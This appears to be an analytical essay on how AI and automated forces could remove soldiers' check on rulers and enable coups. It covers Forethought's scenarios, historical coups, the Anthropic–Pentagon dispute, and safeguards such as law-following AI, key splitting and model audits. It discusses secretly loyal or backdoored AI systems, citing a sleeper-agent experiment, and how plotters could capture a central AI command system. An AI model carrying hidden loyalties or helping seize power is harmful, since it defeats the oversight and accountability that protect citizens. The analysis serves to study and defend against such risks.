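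1. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, resign or tell others what is happening.
2. AI that outperformed the best human experts, and could also control robots, could do these people's work.
3. Developers could train such systems to obey one person, whereas a ruler has to win soldiers' loyalty and keep it.
4. Many leaders would push for this, and some would get it.
5. A leader with such a force could order it to seize power. He would not need to automate the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other units from intervening.

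The fourth step is the most open to doubt. Forethought also expects pressure against it, especially in armed forces, where many people would insist that machines follow the law. But a head of state is often the legal commander of the army, so he has a respectable reason to demand obedience. Designers would struggle to specify when a machine should disobey him, and in a war they might not have time to try. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Such an unresolved conflict seems more likely than an open decision to build a private army.

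Forethought says the argument requires AI "far beyond" what existed in April 2025, and that the military would have to use the machines widely. AI has since improved quickly at programming and mathematics, but replacing infantry also takes machines that can search a building and hold a street, and no army is known to have many of those. The argument doesn't require the machines to be reliably obedient, because, as Forethought points out, a leader might mistake disloyal machines for loyal ones, seize power with them and then lose it to them.

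### Losing the check without a plot

A government could also stop needing its soldiers' consent without anyone intending a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways security forces tie a government to its people. If a government harms its own forces or the population they come from, those forces can overthrow it or let others do so. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both checks, and governments have ordinary reasons to automate. Rival states are doing it, machines save money, and software that stays under control doesn't take bribes or build its own following.

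Both arguments start from the fact that rulers need people to use force for them. Forethought's account requires somebody to want power and take it illegally, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account a series of sensible, lawful purchases is enough to give the government less reason to care what soldiers think. A rule that forbids AI to assist a coup would not prevent this, because nobody would be attempting a coup.

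Kulveit and colleagues support their case with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. The comparison is useful, but rulers with oil money have still depended on their soldiers. Libya's king lost power to young officers in 1969, when the country was already a major oil exporter, and Nigeria's army staged several coups after oil had become the government's main income. Whether a ruler can do without soldiers depends on how much of their work machines can do.

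### How many people a drone force needs

Uncrewed aircraft can need many people. According to American air force figures from 2011, keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, including pilots, mechanics and the analysts who watched its video. Small drones need far fewer. A Ukrainian attack drone crew typically has three or four members, among them a pilot, a navigator and a technician who prepares the explosives.

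Software has begun to reduce the number of people needed to operate drones. Once a pilot has chosen a target, many Ukrainian drones can follow it by themselves over the last few hundred metres. Soldiers using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer said in 2025 that three people could run an attack by a small group of drones, which would otherwise take nine people. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with only ground robots and drones, though people steered the machines from behind the front.

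Cutting the number of people a force needs by two thirds would greatly help a ruler who has too few men he trusts. By Quinlivan's figures, Syria's Alawites could supply only about two thirds of the men needed to keep order, so they could have done it alone if machines had done the other third of the work. Saddam's tribe could supply less than 1 percent of the men Iraq needed, so machines would have had to do nearly all the work. Partial automation could therefore let a ruler from a sizeable minority keep order without the rest of the population long before anyone builds the machines that Forethought describes.

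So far, drones have reduced the number of people Ukraine needs to attack an enemy its crews can see. Most of the people who keep order within a country do so by patrolling, searching homes and guarding buildings, and nobody has documented a similar reduction in that work.

### Engineers and vendors instead of soldiers

A ruler who automates his forces comes to depend on programmers, AI companies and makers of parts, who are less likely than soldiers to be at the scene. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites Kissinger and Allison's observation that governments led the development of nuclear weapons but private companies are driving AI. These people and companies can also refuse to help him, but their refusal takes effect at a different speed, as this rough comparison shows.

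| Who stops helping | What the ruler loses | How soon he feels it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers in the street | Shooting, arrests, control of buildings | At once |
| Drone crews | Their flights, until other crews take over | Minutes or hours |
| Mechanics and ammunition handlers | Further flights after the first wave | Hours or days |
| Software engineers | Repairs and updates | Weeks or months |
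| An AI company | Updates; the whole service, if it runs on the company's computers | Months, or at once |
| Foreign makers of parts | Replacement machines | Months |

A coup is over in hours, so engineers who stop work the next morning are too late. They can do much more before the machines enter service, by refusing to build them or telling others about them. Somebody who controls a live service can act at any time. In 2022, for example, Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to use it for a drone-boat attack on the Russian fleet.

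The best-documented dispute of 2026 over a vendor's limits on the use of its AI is between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. According to the court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused.

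On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar military contractors from dealing with it. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* notes that Hegseth also expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon changed suppliers. The grace period shows how much the Pentagon already depended on Anthropic.

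Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and the courts have split. In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public views. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she described the government's supporting record as "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorized, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but held that they did not matter.

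Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory offer updates. They also cited the model's earlier refusals of government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved these. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case and that the administration urged the court in November to refuse.

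Each side has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that an army cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. One might add that elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide what the army does. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials replied in a court filing that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

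Nothing in this dispute suggests that Hegseth feared or planned a coup. The dispute does test one of Forethought's hopes, that a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could exclude the company and look for another supplier. A vendor's limits therefore delay a determined government by some months if a competitor will accept the work.

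### Guarding against a coup, or carrying one out

A ruler who fears his officers wants forces that will not join a plot, and machines loyal only to him would meet that need. Because they would also obey illegal orders, they would serve him equally well if he later wanted to escape legal limits on his power. Forethought calls this an executive coup, which, unlike an ordinary coup, leaves the ruler in place.

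On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag legislators out of the chamber, which Yoon denied. The troops moved slowly and did not clear it, and less than three hours after the declaration 190 legislators voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited the vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties half-heartedly. Machines that put the president's orders first would have protected him from a mutiny, but they would also have carried out an order to clear the chamber.

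Soldiers need to know when an order is illegal, and they usually ask military lawyers. *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (Brooks, 2025) lists the top lawyers of the American army, navy and air force among the officers President Trump dismissed in early 2025. Brooks writes that their replacements were people the president considered more loyal to his agenda. A president is entitled to dismiss such officers, but the example shows that a leader can influence what his forces regard as legal without changing any law. Brooks also warns against watching only the army, because civilians can use cyberattacks, AI and disinformation to coerce large numbers of people without it.

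### Three safeguards and their problems

Forethought's first proposal is that military AI should follow the law and refuse orders to break it. Forethought acknowledges that in a constitutional crisis, authorities disagree about what the law is, and a machine may lack the facts to judge.

The law may also permit orders that soldiers would refuse. China's constitution at the time allowed the State Council, the country's cabinet, to impose martial law on parts of Beijing, and it did so on 20 May 1989. A law-following machine that received Xu's order on 18 May might have rejected it because martial law had not yet been declared, then deployed two days later. It might still have refused to shoot unarmed people. But Xu objected mainly because he thought the task was wrong, and a rule about legality would not reproduce that objection.

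Forethought more tentatively suggests a stricter rule, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. This would cover Beijing, and it needs less legal judgment from the machine. But it would also stop the weapons from defending an elected government against mutinous soldiers, so a ruler who bought them because he feared a coup would be unlikely to accept it.

The second proposal is to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that no single company's hidden tampering could subvert the whole force. The suppliers must also use different underlying models, or one flaw could affect them all. However, having several suppliers makes it easier for a government to drop a company that objects, and in the Anthropic case, competition weakened the supplier's veto.

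The third proposal is that no one person should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Forethought describes two ways to do this. Different officers could each command a small group of weapons, as they do with soldiers now, or large groups could act only after several officials approve, perhaps with a court able to veto the order.

The protection that comes from requiring several approvals depends on who appoints the approvers. Suppose an order needs signatures from three of five officials, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of signing an illegal one. The order goes through 16 percent of the time. If the ruler has replaced the officials with loyalists who would each sign 90 percent of the time, it goes through 99 percent of the time. Approvals also take time, which an army under attack may not have.

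A ruler who distrusts his officers has another reason to reject this cap, because it gives them back the power to refuse him. The cap is more plausible where a legislature or courts can impose it on the leader. Even there, Forethought admits, a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. But it argues that even imperfect safeguards could stop some leaders, who would seize power only if the means were within easy reach.

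### Would armed forces accept a machine that refuses?

Armies already expect some disobedience. American soldiers have to obey lawful orders, and German law forbids soldiers to obey an order when doing so would be a crime. A machine that refused in the same cases would in principle only be following a rule the army already has.

Armed forces want predictable equipment. Forethought notes that today's military AI systems follow instructions and leave legal judgment to a human operator. In the Anthropic case, Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Anthropic itself says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

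The harm from a mistaken refusal depends on the weapon. If an army flies 3,000 small drones a day and the software wrongly refuses one flight in a thousand, it loses three flights a day, far fewer than it would lose to jamming. The same error rate could be intolerable for a single strike that a whole operation depends on. An enemy could also learn what makes the software refuse and imitate it, for instance by putting hospital markings on a command post.

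A machine could pass a doubtful order to a second officer outside the commander's chain of command, along with the reasons for flagging it. Armies might find that easier to accept than an outright refusal. It would bring a person back into the decision but add some delay, and it would work only while that officer could safely say no.

A ruler could also test machines in a way he cannot test soldiers. The Moscow plotters learned only at the last moment that Alpha would not attack, and a plotter who cannot be sure of his troops has good reason not to try. A ruler with automated forces could simulate the order to clear parliament a thousand times and have engineers retrain the software until it always obeyed. To reveal such changes, Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters it, and storing copies in several safe places.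 The people who keep those copies would need to be out of the ruler's reach.

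## The central command system as a target for coup plotters

Engineers who can retrain a ruler's machines to always obey him can also retrain them to obey someone else. Even a command system that only directs human soldiers is worth capturing. The more of the army it controls, the more a plotter gains by taking it over, and he needs far fewer accomplices than he would to win over the army unit by unit.

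### Levers and bluffs

Quinlivan borrowed his account of a coup from Edward Luttwak, who described it in his 1968 handbook *Coup d'État*. In Luttwak's account, a small part of the state takes control of the rest from the government, and clerks, policemen and soldiers keep following orders, which now come from different people. The plotters therefore try to keep the state working. Their teams target the palace, the military and police headquarters, the communications centres and the leading members of the government at about the same time.

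*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* tests part of this advice against coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Plotters who captured the leader were more likely to succeed, and they were less likely to capture him if he had created a presidential guard.

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist, thinks Luttwak's account treats coups too much like battles. For *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh built a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers who had taken part in coups in Ghana. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most told him that their politics had little to do with the side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side and to avoid a civil war.

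Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what he expects the others to do. Suppose ten garrison commanders would each join a coup only if they expected at least five others to join. With the same number of tanks, all ten would join if they expected the coup to succeed, and none would if they expected it to fail. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. Australian Outlook reports that Singh calls this "making a fact".

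Singh also finds that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, partly because generals control what the rest of the army hears. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* similarly finds that plotters in the Middle East and North Africa did better when the central military leadership backed them. A captain who controlled a central command system could gain the same advantage as a general, because every garrison would read its orders there.

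Orbach, a historian of the German and Japanese plots, accepts Singh's theory but not all of his conclusions. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and his data start in 1950. In February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers in occupying part of Tokyo, and some senior generals seemed ready to join them. The emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, and support for it vanished. Officers believed he was divine, so his order determined which side would win.

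### Berlin, July 1944

The German officers who tried to kill Hitler planned to use an existing command network. General Friedrich Olbricht's office in Berlin had a plan called Valkyrie for deploying the Replacement Army against unrest inside Germany, which Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg and his allies turned into a plan for a coup. From August 1943, the commanders of the military districts had to report the strength and readiness of their Valkyrie units every Friday (Jander 2019, *Coup by Teleprinter*). These reports gave the plotters an up-to-date list of troops, much of it from officers who knew nothing of the plot.

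Stauffenberg's group planned to send its orders to the military districts by teleprinter. In the first message, it announced that Hitler was dead and that "an unscrupulous clique of party leaders" was trying to seize power, so an officer who obeyed would think he was defending the state against a coup. The group also made commanders responsible for securing the communications networks (*Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group*, German History in Documents and Images). In another message, it ordered them to occupy transmitters and telephone exchanges.

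Stauffenberg's bomb went off at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia at 12:42 p.m. on 20 July, but Hitler survived. Stauffenberg did not reach Berlin until about 5 p.m., and the Valkyrie plan gave units up to six hours to get ready. General Erich Fellgiebel, the army's head of signals and a member of the plot, was supposed to cut off the headquarters' communications. He helped hold them up for a few hours, but by late afternoon Hitler's staff were telling the district commanders to ignore the orders from Berlin.

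The plotters had sent a guard battalion under Major Otto Remer to seal off the government quarter. Remer went to see Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, who put him on the telephone to Hitler. Remer then turned his battalion against the plot. The radio then announced that Hitler was alive. Stauffenberg was still sending denials at 9:05 p.m., about two hours before loyal officers had him shot.

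Fellgiebel controlled only part of Germany's military communications. The army had 200,000 signals troops and the air force another 400,000, according to Taylor's popular article for Warfare History Network. Fellgiebel had complained to Hitler about the duplication, but Hitler kept it because he trusted the air force more than the army. It is unclear how much the air force network mattered on 20 July, but no single signals officer could have silenced both.

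Jander thinks the plotters relied too heavily on soldiers obeying orders. Remer obeyed until he had reason to doubt the order, and then he went to see Goebbels to check it. Software that accepted any order with the right codes would not have checked.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, plotters cut off the telephones at the house in Crimea where the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was on holiday. Vladimir Kryuchkov, one of the leaders of the plot, headed the KGB, which ran both Gorbachev's bodyguard and the government's telephone lines. Gorbachev could not use the lines to stop the plot because the people who operated them worked for Kryuchkov.

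But the plotters did not silence Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who was in the parliament building in Moscow with working telephones and fax machines. On the evening of 19 August, the day the plotters announced their takeover, state television showed him reading an appeal from the top of a tank. By Singh's account, as Orbach summarizes it, the plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, but his side spread the message that they were feeble old men and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on the parliament. The Alpha unit's reluctance to storm the building fits this account, since refusing an order is safer for a soldier who expects others to refuse too.

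### Turkey, July 2016

Turkey's plotters did what Singh would have advised: they occupied the state broadcaster and had a newsreader announce that the armed forces had taken over. But President Erdoğan was free, and he spoke to the country by video call on CNN Türk, a private channel. Singh said in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the plotters shut the channel down only afterwards. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup.

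Orbach infers that one broadcast can no longer settle a coup in a modern country, and that street protests matter more than Singh allowed. Luttwak agrees about broadcasting in the preface to the revised edition of *Coup d’État*, since even a small country may have a dozen stations and social media have made each less important. Orbach expects both sides in future coups to try to make the other's news look fake. Better AI video will help them, since plotters could fake a video of a ruler resigning or dismiss a real appeal like Erdoğan's as a forgery.

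Armies have changed less than broadcasting, where state radio has lost its monopoly. A battalion commander may own a smartphone, but his valid orders still come through official channels, which plotters used in Germany in 1944 and in Turkey in 2016. If a ruler routes every order, report and permission through one AI system, that system will have a similar monopoly on communication within the army.

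### Who could capture an AI command system

Three groups are close enough to such a system to take it over without fighting the army.

| Group | What its members control | What they could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guards | The buildings and who enters them | Shut the system down, or keep loyal staff out |
| Operators | Incoming reports and outgoing orders | Send orders that look genuine, or hold back a warning |
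| Developers | The software and its updates | Change how the system behaves before the ruler uses it |

The threat from guards is the easiest for a ruler to understand, since he already worries about who guards the palace. Guards who seize the building that houses the command system may not know how to operate it, but they may only need to switch it off. If loyal units have learned to wait for the system's permission before acting, shutting it down will keep many of them in barracks for the first few hours.

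Operators of the central command system can do more while attracting less attention. An operator can show every garrison a map on which the others appear to have already joined the coup. This works like the broadcast Singh describes, but in a form that officers are used to believing. The operator also knows which units are short of fuel and how long they need to get ready, as Stauffenberg did from his Friday reports.

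Developers could build a secret loyalty into an AI system, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent owner. The system would pass its tests and obey the ruler until it was time to obey someone else. Unlike a singularly loyal system, which openly obeys one person, it would leave the ruler unaware of whom it served.

Forethought considers the heads of AI companies the most likely source of secret loyalties in AI systems. A chief executive who had replaced his staff with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and no human engineers would be there to report it. That generation would design the one after it, and armed forces might eventually buy its descendants.

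The full scenario requires AI that can do the engineers' work and a military that relies on the result. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained language models to behave well until a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. This laboratory experiment is evidence that hidden behaviour can survive ordinary training, but not that anybody has put it in a military system. A cruder version of the scenario doesn't need advanced AI, because a programmer could always leave himself a way into software he wrote.

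### What counterbalancing does to coups

The traditional protection against losing one command is to have several. The political scientist Erica De Bruin tested how well this works with data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*).

Counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed. De Bruin's early figures, published in *Foreign Affairs* and reposted by Strategic Study India as *Coup-Proofing for Dummies* (2014), put the average success rate at about 40 percent. The rate was 21 percent in countries with three or more overlapping forces, and 14 percent where ethnic or party ties bound those forces to the ruler. These countries may differ in other ways, so counterbalancing may not explain the whole gap.

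Counterbalancing doesn't seem to make coup attempts rarer. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) found no drop in attempts, and found that creating a new force raised the odds of one in the following year. This is surprising under the coup model from the discussion of monitoring. With V = L = 1 and no detection, cutting a coup's chance of success from 40 to 21 percent raises the level of u above which officers would plot from 0.20 to 0.58. Attempts should therefore fall, unless the new force also makes officers' lives worse. De Bruin thinks it does, because officers resent losing money and recruits to a rival.

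The type of force may matter too. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, new militias and new intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts, while presidential guards and militarized police made no significant difference. The review notes that De Bruin can't exclude the possibility that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. By contrast, Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, cites his own earlier finding that stronger coup-proofing structures reduced coup attempts as well as their success. The two studies may be measuring different things, since a country with long-established rival forces is in a different position from one that has just created a new force.

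Even on De Bruin's findings, counterbalancing may help a ruler who only wants to stay in power. Coup attempts would have to nearly double to cancel out a fall in the success rate from 40 to 21 percent. But counterbalancing also puts everyone else at risk, because rival armed forces make a failed coup more likely to become a civil war. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963 and one in 1965 that led to civil war.

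### One system for rival forces

A central command system puts the forces that counterbalancing keeps separate under a single chain of command. If the army, the palace guard and the police all take orders through the same software, whoever captures it commands the forces that were supposed to stop a coup.

De Bruin's explanation of why counterbalancing works suggests which connections are the most dangerous. In the sixteen coup attempts she studied, twelve of which failed, rival forces mattered mainly because some soldiers had a reason to resist, and much less because plotters had trouble coordinating with them. A militia or guard that expects a military government to disband it has reason to fight. In Venezuela in 2002, Hugo Chávez's presidential guard retook the palace from the men who had overthrown him.

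If De Bruin is right, a ruler can let rival forces share a good deal of information, as long as the guard can still move and shoot against orders from the central system. The guard would need its own ammunition and vehicles, and permission to act that nobody can withdraw remotely. Under Singh's theory, the guard's commander also needs an independent way to check the system's map, such as a separate telephone line to the ruler or his own men on the bridges. Otherwise, if the map shows that every other unit has joined the coup, he may decide that resistance is pointless.

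Keeping forces this separate hampers them in battle. In northern Iraq before 2014, the army shared responsibility with the border guard and the federal police, and soldiers sometimes could not identify each other. De Bruin quotes a police commander who complained of "so many people wearing different uniforms" that men at checkpoints didn't know whom they were letting through. A single data system would solve that problem, so a ruler at war will be tempted to connect all the forces.

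Two separate command systems, built and operated by different people, would preserve some of the old protection. But they would sometimes give contradictory orders, as Berlin and East Prussia did in 1944. District commanders in 1944 telephoned and judged which orders to follow, but an automated unit would need a rule written in advance. If it does nothing when orders conflict, a plotter needs only one of the systems to paralyse it. If it obeys the latest order, the side that sends more orders will control it.

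### Three people with keys

A ruler can also divide the power to give important orders or change the software, so that no one can use the system alone. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a code into parts so that a set number of holders must combine theirs to rebuild it.

Suppose three people each hold part of the code to the command system, and any two parts are enough to use it. Each holder independently has a 10 percent chance of being disloyal. Plotters capture the system if at least two holders are disloyal. The chance that exactly two are disloyal is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 percent, and the chance that all three are is 0.1 percent, for a total of 2.8 percent.

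| Holders needed | Disloyal holders can use the system | Disloyal holders can block it | Enough holders are available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one | 27.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 72.9% |

Requiring all three makes capture very unlikely, but in more than a quarter of cases the holders can't all be reached when the ruler needs them. Nuclear locks involve the same always/never trade-off. The rule also gives every holder a veto, which helps a plotter who only wants to stop loyal units from responding. Requiring two of the three is the best compromise here, because compared with the loosest rule it lowers availability by less than three percentage points and cuts the risk of capture by about nine tenths.

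These figures assume that the holders turn disloyal independently, but conspirators recruit each other. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that all three join the same plot, and that each may also turn disloyal independently, which brings his total chance of disloyalty to 10 percent. The risk of capture is then 5.8 percent if two holders are needed. If all three are needed, it is still 5.0 percent, fifty times the figure in the table, because requiring a third signature doesn't protect against a plot that includes all three holders.

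A ruler can reduce the risk of key holders conspiring against him by choosing people who dislike each other, such as a brother, a security chief and a party official. But he can't forbid them to meet if they have to agree on orders during a war. The keys also work only if the software enforces them, so they don't protect against a developer who has built the system to accept orders without them.

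### Whom the ruler still has to trust

The system has to be staffed day and night, and keeping one post always filled takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness. Saddam's tribe had perhaps 2,900 men of fighting age. If one in 200 could do this work, the tribe could supply about 15 people, enough for three posts. A ruler who staffs his missile brigade with relatives will probably not have enough relatives who can maintain the system's software.

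A ruler could have an existing organization run the central command system. The army's signals branch has the skills, but the German army's signals chief was part of the 1944 plot against Hitler. Rulers usually choose a security service to watch the army, but in 1991 the KGB used its control of Gorbachev's guards and telephones against him. Foreign engineers have no clan or regiment in the country and couldn't easily rule it themselves, which is partly why some rulers once hired foreign bodyguards. But the engineers would probably answer to their own government or to the company that can switch off the service.

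A ruler who can't read code can't check the system himself, and nobody can yet determine a large AI model's loyalties from its internal numbers. Forethought recommends audits of the model, its training data and the code used to train it, along with security strong enough to stop even the developer's senior executives from tampering. This would help a ruler as much as a parliament. But the auditors need full access, and they must be able to report wrongdoing by the ruler's favourite engineer. A ruler who has spent years removing people who bring him bad news may not get an honest audit. If he uses a second AI system as the auditor, he has to trust whoever trained it.

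The ruler can still reduce the number of people he has to trust and treat those few well. Keeping forty engineers content costs much less than keeping 10,000 officers content, and in the coup model contented people are the easiest to deter. But misjudging one of the engineers would be more dangerous, because each could do more damage than a colonel with a tank battalion. Good treatment also doesn't guarantee loyalty. Gorbachev himself appointed Kryuchkov to run the KGB, less than three years before Kryuchkov helped lead the August 1991 coup against him.
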